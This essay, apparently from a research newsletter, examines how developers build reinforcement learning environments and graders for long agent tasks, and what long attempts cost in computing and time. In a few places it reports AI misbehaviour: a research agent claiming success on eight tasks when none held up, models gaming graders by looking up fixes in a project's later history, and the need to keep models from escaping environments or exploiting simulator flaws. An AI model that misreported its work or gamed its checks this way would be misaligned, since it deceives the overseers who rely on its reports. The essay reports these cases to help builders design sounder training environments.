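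Ding and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap and measured it for research agents. They examined 24 runnable systems, most of them built on language models. While 83% had released their code, only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result, and the same share reported any method of checking whether a finding was new. Of the nine systems that could run the whole research cycle on their own, only one, which predates language-model agents, had an outside check that validated its results within the cycle.

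The survey covers a small sample, and its two coders agreed less often on the more interpretive questions than on which files a team had released. What a company publishes is also weak evidence of what it keeps for training. A developer training its own agents can record every command and rerun any experiment, so it can check more than outside reviewers can, but it still has to do the checking. Ding and colleagues describe a test in which a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and independent checks confirmed none of those successes. A grader that read only the agent's reports could have given it full marks.

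## Where the training tasks come from

Even with perfect grading, training needs a supply of new tasks, because a model learns nothing more from a task it always solves. DeepSeek gathered about 80,000 tasks for the kind of training R1-Zero went through. The R1-Zero run drew 332,800 questions, enough to go through a collection of that size about four times. A stronger model would always solve many of those questions from the start, so its developer would have to find harder ones.

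For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs about the tasks they build or buy. Several wanted the model to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Tasks at the bottom of that range take a lot of compute, because the model needs many attempts to succeed. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 28% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 73% of the time. A developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Some tasks that the model can't solve at first become useful later in the same run, so a good collection covers a wide range of difficulty.

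Published collections go out of date quickly. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, ran Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, on several sets of programming and command-line tasks. The last row is their own collection:

| Collection | Tasks | Median time per attempt | Success in one try | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,100 | 2.0 minutes | 47% | 52% |
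| TMAX-15K | 14,600 | 1.3 minutes | 74% | 80% |
| SETA | 4,500 | 1.2 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| Endless Terminals | 3,300 | 0.5 minutes | 83% | 89% |
| CLI-Gym | 1,700 | 1.9 minutes | 69% | 74% |
| Tev-Gym | 1,170 | 12.4 minutes | 29% | 40% |

This model never solved 48% of the SWE-smith tasks in eight tries, and it solved the others about 90% of the time on average. Most of the 50,100 tasks would therefore give it eight identical grades, so they are a worse match for the model than the overall 47% success rate makes them look.

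### Building one environment

Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Airbnb. The builder creates the pages, fills them with realistic listings and prices, and makes the search filters work. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates. The builder writes the instructions, works out the right answer and adds a short program that checks the model's answer against it. A copy of a website or a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

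The grader has to accept all correct work and reject everything else, and builders make mistakes on both counts. OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry by 硅星人Pro, also cites the 59.4% figure.

Graders also accept work they shouldn't. For example, if the environment contains a project's full history, a model asked to fix a bug can look up the fix in a later version. People who build environments told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was their most important measure of quality and takes many rounds of revision to achieve.

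A pass rate of zero is hard to interpret because the task may be too difficult for the model or impossible for anyone. Builders can find out which by asking a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer, but for a week-long project they would have to pay for another week of work.

The software also has to keep working throughout the training run. Patel and AJ write that the environment must respond quickly, recover from crashes, handle many attempts at once and cope with a model that uses up the machine's memory. It must also keep intruders out and prevent the model from getting outside the environment. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many builders have an AI model write a copy of a website, and that the result is buggy and useless for training.

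Mistakes like these waste computing as well as the price of the task. Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. That is more than most tasks cost to buy.

### Hired experts

Most of the money for new tasks goes through companies that hire professionals. Mercor, one of the largest, works with tens of thousands of them. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She turns cases from her own career into questions, some in a patient's words and some in medical jargon. Mercor's experts consult others in their field to write a rubric, then use it to grade the model's answers. They can earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

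Developers buy recordings of work as well as tasks. Micro1, another startup, plans to spend $1 billion within a year on companies' internal documents and messages, which it will resell to AI developers, as Inc. Russia reports, citing Business Insider. It turns some of this material into a simulated workplace that stops at a fixed date. These are typical prices from the reporting of 2025 and 2026:

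| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Record of one user's actions in an app (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) |
| Complete record of a piece of work (China) | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |
| Internal data of a medium-sized company | $100,000 to $2 million |

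Exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive rights. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that sellers without an exclusive deal have a reason to resell an environment quickly, because it loses value as models improve and selling it to another customer costs almost nothing.

The business is growing fast. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. At $100 an hour, the contractors' share would pay for about 4 million hours of expert work in six months. Scale AI, an older rival, said that reinforcement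 learning had grown from less than a quarter of its training work to more than half in six months (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on environments alone. The research firm PitchBook values the market for expert help with reinforcement learning at $17 billion or more, while Gartner puts all spending on AI data at less than $1 billion in 2025 and nearly $6.5 billion in 2027, so the two firms must be counting different things. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) includes a widely quoted figure of $500 million a year for Chinese labs' purchases from American vendors, but that figure covers data labelling in general, not only environments.

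Developers still spend far more on computing than on environments. In 2025, Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In the first half of 2026, its computing bill for training, research and internal use was at least $5.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Long tasks cost more to write, but a large developer could afford them. Hu and colleagues say that each task in the human-written collections of long tasks takes weeks of expert effort. If an expert spent three 40-hour weeks on a task at $100 an hour, it would cost $12,000. Ten thousand such tasks would cost $120 million and take about 600 person-years of work.

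Organizing all those people may be harder than paying them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, and that the main bottleneck was managing them and checking their work. Someone has to check, for example, whether contractors had a language model write the tasks. 硅星人Pro reports that model developers have started testing whether each data purchase improves their models, and have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be poor.

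### Mining code repositories

Software projects contain a huge supply of tasks that people have already solved. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which describes the problem and includes the new code, and often tests as well. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the SWE-rebench project turns these into tasks automatically:

1. Software collects about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 public projects and keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem properly and that add or change tests.
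2. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
3. Software installs the old version and runs the tests. At least one test must fail.
4. It then applies the programmer's fix. Every failing test must now pass, and no other test may break.

Only 21,336 tasks remain, fewer than 5% of the pull requests. SWE-smith gets more tasks from each project by breaking working code. A language model can add a subtle error or undo an earlier fix, or a simple program can flip a condition or delete a loop. The pipeline also combines several small bugs into a harder task. It keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail.

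DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to train its V3.2 model. Private code is also in demand, partly because pretraining data already includes so much public code. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend huge sums on companies' repositories, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed startups to get their code.

Newer projects apply the same ideas to general computer work. CLI-Gym turns a working system back into a broken one, and Terminal-Universe builds environments from records of agents' earlier work. But in every one of these collections that Hu and colleagues timed, the typical attempt takes two minutes or less.

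The mined tasks are short partly because programmers divide their work into small changes. A developer could remove a feature that took a team three months to build and ask the model to write it again, but the old tests often depend on the names and structure the team chose. A model that designed the feature differently, and perhaps better, would fail them.

### Translating mathematics into formal problems

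Mathematics has the largest supply of tasks because a proof checker can grade a proof of any formally stated problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on such problems. According to the company's 2025 paper in *Nature*, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million formal statements in Lean.

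Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them, because it tried to prove or disprove each statement and Lean could check the result either way. A mistranslation produces a different problem, which can still be a good one to train on. But a mistake in a software task usually makes the grader reward the wrong behavior.

For the hardest Olympiad problems, DeepMind also generated large numbers of variations on each one, many of them easier, and trained AlphaProof on those. This gave AlphaProof a curriculum for a single problem, though it took days of computing. Nobody knows how to produce similar graded variations for most kinds of work.

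### Synthetic environments and copied software

Developers can have language models build training environments on a large scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, an open model it released in July 2025. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. Other models played the users and simulated what the tools returned. A grading model then kept the attempts that met a rubric, mostly as examples for K2 to imitate.

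DeepSeek went further with V3.2 in December 2025. An agent filled a database, wrote tools for using it, set a task, and wrote a solution and a program to check answers. It then made the task harder in stages. DeepSeek looked for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip under many constraints, and kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 tries. That left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

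Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) extends this approach to work that no program can check, such as memos and legal chronologies, with a separately designed reward for each task. Training raised an open model's scores on six tests of office work by 4.1 points on average. On the company's own tests, the trained model outscored Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Claude. Those tests are likely to resemble the training tasks, so the comparison probably overstates the model's ability.

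In 2025, Mechanize proposed another source of tasks, called replication training. The model gets a detailed description of an existing program and a copy it can run, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Existing software ranges from tiny utilities to products that took hundreds of people several years to build, so this could supply tasks of almost any length, each with a reference solution that already exists.

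The builder has to stop the model from copying the original. Mechanize also acknowledges that reproducing a program exactly is an unusual job for a programmer. The original's designers already decided what the program should do, and making those decisions can be the hardest part of a real project.

### Tev-Gym: damaging a correct world

Tev-Gym, which Hu and colleagues at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles published in October 2026, is a more systematic attempt to produce long tasks. When a language model generates a task's instructions, files and grader separately, the three can describe slightly different problems. Tev-Gym instead derives all three from one hidden, correct "world".

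In one environment, the agent gets six months of messy sales data from a shop and has to rebuild a clean database and write two summary files. The software makes the task as follows:

1. A program generates the correct customers, products and sales, and decides in advance which records it will damage and how.
2. It works out the stages of the repair and which stages depend on others. The longest chain of dependent stages sets the length of the task.
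3. It writes the correct data out as ordinary files, then checks that it can recover the whole world from them.
4. It damages the files by, for example, duplicating records, removing others or changing the names of categories. Each kind of damage is reversible, so the damaged files still determine the right answer.
5. It writes the agent's instructions and keeps the correct world hidden for grading.

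One program can produce many environments by starting from new random numbers, and each takes about 30 seconds of ordinary computing. No one has to solve a task to find its answer, and making the world larger makes the task longer. The software runs eight sets of checks before accepting an environment, including one in which 14 attempts to cheat must all score zero.

The collection has 1,170 environments in seven domains: software engineering, data engineering, computer science research, mathematics and operations research, security, infrastructure administration and quantum computing.

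The hidden world also provides partial credit. After each turn, a program scores how much of every stage is correct. A stage can't count for more than the stages it depends on, so the progress score is

Φ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_km_k

where the weights w add up to 1 and m is the lowest score among a stage and everything it depends on. Suppose three stages have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and scores of 1, 0.5 and 1, and the third depends on the second. The third counts as 0.5, and Φ is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.65.

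The reward for a whole attempt is 1 for submitting a correct result, plus 0.25 × Φ. A successful attempt receives 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so partial credit alone can't exceed the reward for finishing, as it could under T1's reward. During training, each turn gets credit for the progress that follows it.

In one group, all eight attempts at a database task failed. Two submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of space for text, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. With partial credit, the model could still learn from the differences between these attempts.

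Hu and colleagues used the full collection to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They tested it on the computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam and from two versions of Terminal-Bench whose tasks take an expert about eight hours. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

| Test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, one try | 12% | 16% | 28% |
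| Agents' Last Exam, best of five tries | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, one try | 9% | 14% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, one try | 4% | 10% | 52% |

The trained model matches Claude Opus 5 only on the second row, where it gets five tries. The test is also small. The percentages fit a set of 18 tasks, which would mean the model went from solving three to five. On each version of Terminal-Bench, it gained about one task per run.

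The team also trained a larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its single-try success rate rose from 29% to 37%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries stayed at 56%. As in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, training mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve.

It is hard to tell how much the hidden world contributed apart from the partial credit. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter model, training on Tev-Gym with an all-or-nothing reward left the average score on Agents' Last Exam at 0.25, where it began. Training on tasks written by a language model gave 0.23, and training on Tev-Gym tasks with a grader written by a language model gave 0.24. Only partial credit made a clear difference, raising the score to between 0.28 and 0.29. But exact partial credit is possible only because the software has access to the correct state at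 every stage.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that all the training environments are synthetic and run in a terminal, that the best commercial models remain well ahead on the hardest tests, and that people must write and check new components for each new kind of work. The tasks are also short compared with a week's work. Gemini 3.6 Flash takes about six times as long on them as on SWE-smith's tasks, and the training limited each attempt to 64 actions.

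### Models that set their own tasks

A developer could avoid writing tasks if a model could generate its own. Self-play works well in Go because each player faces an opponent that improves at the same rate, and the rules determine who won. In a simulated office or house, however, a model may invent tasks that are impossible or whose results it can't check.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by having the model that sets a task carry it out first. This "proposer" explores the environment, states a goal and works towards it. Each time it marks a subtask as complete, the software saves the state of the environment. The proposer then writes the final description of what it has done. A second model, the "solver", starts where the proposer started and is given only this description. If it brings about the same changes, it receives a reward of 1. Otherwise,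 its reward is the fraction of subtasks whose saved states it reached.

The proposer earns a reward for difficulty of

1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the solver's pass rate. This gives 1 for a task the solver passes half the time, 0.4 at a pass rate of 20%, and nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The proposer also gets small bonuses for including more subtasks and using a greater variety of actions. Training alternates between the two models, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves.

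On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of the test tasks. Training on human-written tasks gave 62.7%, and AppWorld's data took five months to produce, according to its paper. Smaller agents beat the best earlier self-play method by 18.7 points on ALFWorld's household tasks and by 7.2 points on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Starting with self-play and then switching to human-written tasks improved the final results in all three environments.

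This makes a good case that a model can produce its own curriculum inside an existing environment. But people still had to build the apps, the house and the laboratory. The proposer also has to reach the goal itself, so setting a week-long task would take it a week of work. It has an advantage over the solver, because it can find an interesting result by chance and describe it afterwards, while the solver has to reach that result on purpose.

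Comparing final states also limits the tasks to those where successful attempts leave the same record, such as booking a particular flight. It doesn't work for writing reports, because two equally good reports will differ.

### Whether a week-long project can be packaged

There is a good argument that building long environments is just an engineering cost. Developers spend much more on computing than on tasks, and synthetic tasks can be very cheap. The ones Tencent made for T1 cost about five cents each. Models are also doing more of the construction. Coding agents helped write the programs behind Tev-Gym, and ChinaTalk notes that a developer who waits long enough can have GPT-6 Astra build an environment instead of buying one.

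OpenAI says its agents succeed at building environments only 29% of the time, so automation isn't complete yet. A low success rate would be tolerable if software could reliably pick out the good environments. Tev-Gym's checks can pick out some of them, but they rely on a world that is known to be correct. For an open-ended project, deciding whether the grader rewards the right work takes the same expert judgement that developers are trying to save.

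The more serious objection is that packaging a project removes much of what makes it hard. To create an environment, somebody has to write down the goal, gather the files and decide what counts as success. On a real project, these steps can take up most of the week. Suppose a manager asks an employee to find out why customers are leaving. The employee has to discover which records exist, persuade another department to share them, and perhaps report that the customers never left and the billing system miscounted them. In the packaged version, the agent gets a folder of records with a planted billing error and a grader that checks whether it found the error. It can learn to search records thoroughly, but it also learns to assume that there is always an error and that the folder has everything it needs.

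Developers can build some of this difficulty back into training environments. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine a code editor, a browser and a copy of Slack, so that a message asking for a different feature can arrive halfway through the job. A simulated workplace made from Micro1's data would include the irrelevant files and contradictory messages of a real company. But the data contains only the replies to messages that employees sent. If the agent sends a different message, another model has to generate the reply, and the agent learns to deal with that model's simulation of a colleague.

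The engineering view looks more accurate for software and data work, because a program can check the finished product and existing code provides many of the answers. Even in these fields, the tasks in the public collections take an agent only minutes. Nobody has shown that tasks can be mass-produced for projects that depend on other people or on events outside the computer.

Training environments don't need to reproduce every difficulty of real work if skills learned in simpler environments carry over. Chetan Rane, who leads reinforcement learning environments at Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that some of this happens, "but there are fundamental limitations." Tev-Gym's gains on eight-hour tasks support his claim that some skills carry over. A useful next experiment would be to train copies of one model on packaged tasks with and without changing goals, missing files and simulated colleagues,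 then compare them on real projects that haven't been cleaned up.

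## What long attempts cost in computing and calendar time

A developer with plenty of long tasks and a reliable grader would still have to wait for the model to attempt the tasks. Training rounds have to happen one after another, so the developer can run short of time even with plenty of computing power.

Suppose each round covers 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt is a million tokens long, the low end of Lambert's estimate for the harder problems ahead. That makes 4,096 attempts and about 4 billion tokens per update. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, an attempt takes 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. At 100 million tokens, the top of Lambert's range, it takes 11.6 days. If all the attempts in a round run side by side and nothing else takes any time, 90 days of training look like this:

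| | 1-million-token attempts | 100-million-token attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| Tokens per update | 4.1 billion | 410 billion |
| Updates in 90 days | About 780 | About 8 |
| Tokens in 90 days | 3.2 trillion | 3.2 trillion |

The totals in the last row match because the same 4,096 streams of text run for the same 90 days. The longer attempts use roughly as much computing as the shorter ones but allow a hundredth as many updates. Doubling the number of chips would make each update more accurate, but there would still be only eight, compared with 10,400 in R1-Zero's training.

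Faster chips generating 1,000 tokens a second would shorten the longer attempts to 28 hours and allow 78 updates in 90 days. But agents also spend time waiting for programs to compile and experiments to run. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) reported that this coding model had worked on a single task for more than 24 hours. If every attempt took that long, a developer who waited for each round to finish could make at most 90 updates in 90 days.

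Splitting a task among several agents can shorten an attempt too. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Moonshot AI tested swarms of subagents as a way for its Kimi K2.5 model to handle long tasks. A hundred agents sharing a 100-million-token job equally would finish in 2.8 hours, but only if none had to wait for another's results.

Developers also try to avoid running long attempts before they are useful. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a run that first capped attempts at 8,000 tokens, then doubled the cap in stages to 128,000. The software made 16 attempts at each problem and continued to 128 attempts only if between 5% and 80% of the first 16 succeeded. But if each attempt took 100 million tokens, the first 16 alone would use 1.6 billion tokens per problem.

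### Updating before slow attempts finish

Attempts in the same round can differ greatly in length. In the simplest version of the loop, the chips that train the model sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. Many developers now use asynchronous training instead, in which some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model with whichever attempts have finished.

The drawback, as Lambert noted, is that a slow attempt comes partly or wholly from an outdated version of the model. The number of updates since that version is the attempt's lag. The software corrects for the difference by multiplying each token's advantage by

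ρ = π_current(token) ÷ π_old(token)

If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, ρ is 1.5 and the token counts 1.5 times as much. An exact correction for a whole attempt would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. If 1,000 tokens had each become just 1% more likely, the product would be about 21,000, and that attempt would far outweigh all the others. Developers therefore usually correct each token separately and limit the ratio's effect, an approximation that gets worse as the lag grows.

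Experiments confirm that lag harms training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) varied only the maximum lag allowed in training and found that raising it slowed early learning. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that updates become more brittle as the lag grows, which can destabilize the later stages of training. It addresses this by setting tighter limits on the tokens with the largest lag.

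Long attempts become the most outdated because the model is updated more times while writing them. Microsoft AI found this with its longest attempts, which were typically at the hardest problems, and lowered the learning rate by 10% at greater lengths to compensate. It released a new version after every five small updates and discarded any attempt from a version more than eight releases (40 updates) old. Chengxi Taylor, a co-founder of the London company General Reasoning, says in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026) that a lag of up to eight steps is normally fine in her team's experience.

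A limit on lag also limits the number of updates. If an attempt takes d days and can be at most k updates out of date, the developer can make only k updates in those d days. A run of T days therefore allows about

k × T ÷ d

updates. With a limit of eight, the 100-million-token attempts allow about 62 updates in 90 days instead of 8. Microsoft's limit of 40 would allow about 310. Asynchronous training therefore speeds up the loop by a factor of k, but doubling the length of an attempt still halves the number of updates. Taylor makes the same point in the AI Engineer talk: if attempts take weeks, the lag exceeds the limit and the chips have to sit idle.

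Some developers let an attempt continue under the updated model. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes pausing long attempts, updating the model and resuming them, but discarding an attempt if its oldest part is more than three updates out of date. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less wasteful rule that excludes only the outdated tokens from training. On very long attempts, this rule would discard the beginning. With an update every hour and a limit of eight updates, an attempt lasting 278 hours would contribute only its last eight hours, or about 3% of its tokens, so the model would not learn how to start a project.

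A developer can also save the state of the environment partway through an attempt and start new attempts from there. Starting nine-tenths of the way through a 100-million-token attempt would cut the wait from 11.6 days to 28 hours. But the model would practise only the last tenth, starting from work that an earlier version had done. To practise the first tenth without running to the end, it would need a grade at that point, either from a partial check or from a value function. Taylor's team favours value functions for this reason, despite the errors they introduce. Saving the state also requires everything relevant to be inside the computer, because restoring it can't undo outside events, such as a customer reading the agent's email.

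Even when the chips are busy, they do less useful work in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. To estimate training costs, Epoch AI assumes developers get 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training on it.

### Working past the context limit

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once. Taylor puts the current limit at about a million tokens, so a 100-million-token attempt would fill the window a hundred times. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Compaction also helps because long contexts make models less accurate, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

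A summary that leaves out an important file name or error message can ruin the rest of the attempt, so developers have started to train models to write better ones. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain how the coding company Cursor does this with its Composer model:

1. Composer works on a task until its context reaches a set length.
2. The software asks it to summarize the context.
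3. Composer thinks about what to keep and writes the summary.
4. It continues from the summary, along with a few records such as its plan and the remaining tasks.

Composer can summarize its work several times in one attempt, and the final reward applies to every token it wrote, including the summaries. Summaries that keep the right details therefore become more likely, for the same reason that checking did in R1-Zero. In Cursor's tests, this training halved the errors that compaction caused, compared with using carefully written summarizing instructions. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 when using the instructions.

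In one test, an early version of Composer had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It succeeded after 170 turns. Along the way, it summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. Cassano and Rush reproduce this summary, which lists the files Composer had written, the bugs it had fixed, the remaining problem (the program still stopped before drawing a picture) and suggestions for what to investigate next.

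OpenAI says GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max is its first model "natively trained" to use compaction and can work coherently over millions of tokens, but doesn't explain how it trained the model. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail a method that the Chinese company Z.ai uses for its GLM-5.2 model. They first measured how much summaries matter by having one model do the programming and different models write the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending only on which model wrote the summaries.

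They then trained models to do both jobs, with the final result as the only reward. GLM-4.5-Air reached 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up 6.6 and 4.9 points from its scores with compaction before this training. Some of that improvement would probably have come from any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Compaction makes attempts vary even more in duration, so the team made one attempt per task and used a critic, which avoids GRPO's wait for the slowest attempt in each group.

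These attempts were still fairly short. GLM-4.5-Air had a window of 80,000 tokens and could summarize up to three times, for a total of about 320,000 tokens. On much longer attempts, the credit assignment problem would make the final reward a poor guide to the quality of any one summary.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal. It compares what the model does after reading the summary with what it would have done with the full history, and rewards summaries that keep the two similar. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-plus, a test of online research, and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on the task reward alone. The signal doesn't depend on how the task ends, so it should weaken less as tasks get longer. But if the model would have made a mistake with the full history, this method rewards a summary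 that leads to the same mistake.

Compaction makes longer attempts possible, but it doesn't make them any faster.

### Results that arrive months later

Some results arrive long after a short attempt ends. A model might write a marketing plan in an hour, but the sales figures that show whether it worked could take three months. If training can only use attempts from versions of the model up to eight updates old, the developer can make only one update about every 11 days.

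A developer also can't restart a real situation from the same point. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that thousands of agents can attempt it from the same starting point. He thinks this partly explains why models have been slow to learn to use websites. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item is easy, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Copies of websites can solve that problem, but Patel sees no equivalent for winning a court case or building a company, where results can take years and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed.

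For predictions, a developer can avoid the wait by using the past. Suppose the question is whether a company will meet its sales target for the year. The developer chooses a year that is already over but too recent for the model's pretraining text to cover, and gives the model only documents from before the result. The software can then grade the forecast immediately. One common penalty is the Brier score:

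(p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. A model can't lower its average penalty by exaggerating or understating its confidence.

This method has several weaknesses. A web page edited after the question's date can reveal the answer. Each new round of pretraining also makes more old questions unusable, because their outcomes may be in the training data. The answers to a thousand questions about one year's economy depend on many of the same events, so a model learns less from them than from a thousand unrelated questions. History can be used to check a prediction, but not to find out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

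General Reasoning's KellyBench, which Taylor describes in the AI Engineer talk, tests agents on a problem where this last weakness hardly matters. The agents start with £100,000, build statistical models and bet on a year of past Premier League football matches in a simulated market. Replaying the season works because placing a bet doesn't change who wins the match. A simulated shop couldn't rely on last year's sales records, because changing the prices would have changed the sales. Every leading model tested on KellyBench lost money on average. The benchmark doesn't show whether training on past seasons would help, but a developer could use the same setup to find out.

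A simulator fills this gap by calculating what would have happened. For the crop trial, a program could simulate the soil, weather and plants through a whole growing season in seconds. The model could then train on thousands of seasons before any real planting. But the program would cover only what its designers understood. The model would also tend to learn to exploit the program's errors, as it does with flaws in graders, so it might learn a planting schedule that works only in the simulator. The developer could check for this with real harvests, but each check would take a season.

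Simulators are most reliable for processes that people understand well. They are much less reliable for business, law or politics, where results depend on how other people respond. Taylor argues that current simulations capture too little of this, since the people in real situations have different beliefs and goals.

### What more training computing buys

A developer could also accept a slow loop and spend more on computing, though with poor returns by Ord's estimate in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. Letting a model use 100 times as much computing to think about each answer improves its results considerably. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much training computing to produce the same improvement.

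The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. One plots the model's accuracy on AIME problems against the amount of training, and the other plots it against the amount of thinking per answer, both on logarithmic scales. A roughly 100-fold increase in thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about four tenfold increases in training, compared with two in thinking.

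The 10,000 is a round number, since at 33 points per 100-fold increase, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much training. Ord also checked a later OpenAI chart, which fits his estimate well. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. The estimate also fits a comparison of o1 and o3. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores.

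Attempts that get longer during training could explain part of the poor return. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, 100 times as much computing allows only ten times as many steps. A model that gained a fixed amount from each tenfold increase in steps would gain only half as much from each tenfold increase in computing. R1-Zero's attempts grew steadily longer during training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's did.

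These returns were acceptable while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget. In one of Ord's examples, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of the argument (October 2025), Ord expected room for perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. The November version allowed for a 100-fold increase.

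Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more thinking is often more efficient, but objects that Ord relies on a few points from charts with little detail. Better algorithms can also change the slope. The reply cites a study in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less computing than o1 or o3 used. If the slope of OpenAI's line doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would fall to 100-fold.

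The reply also argues that reasoning is getting cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, although it notes that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

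Falling costs should make long attempts cheaper in training too. If costs fell tenfold a year, an attempt 100 times as long would cost the same after two years. But that rate applies to things models can already do, and a developer training the best model wants it to learn things no model can do yet.

The charts also show accuracy gains only on short mathematics problems. Microsoft AI reports similar steady gains over thousands of steps in both mathematics and software engineering, with no sign that training had stopped working. But these gains were also logarithmic, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much training. No comparable public curve exists for tasks that take days.

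### The 2025 forecast

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that reasoning training would soon run into the overall limit on computing. OpenAI had used ten times as much computing on this training for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. At that pace, reasoning training would use as much computing as the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training computing as a whole, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow as well.

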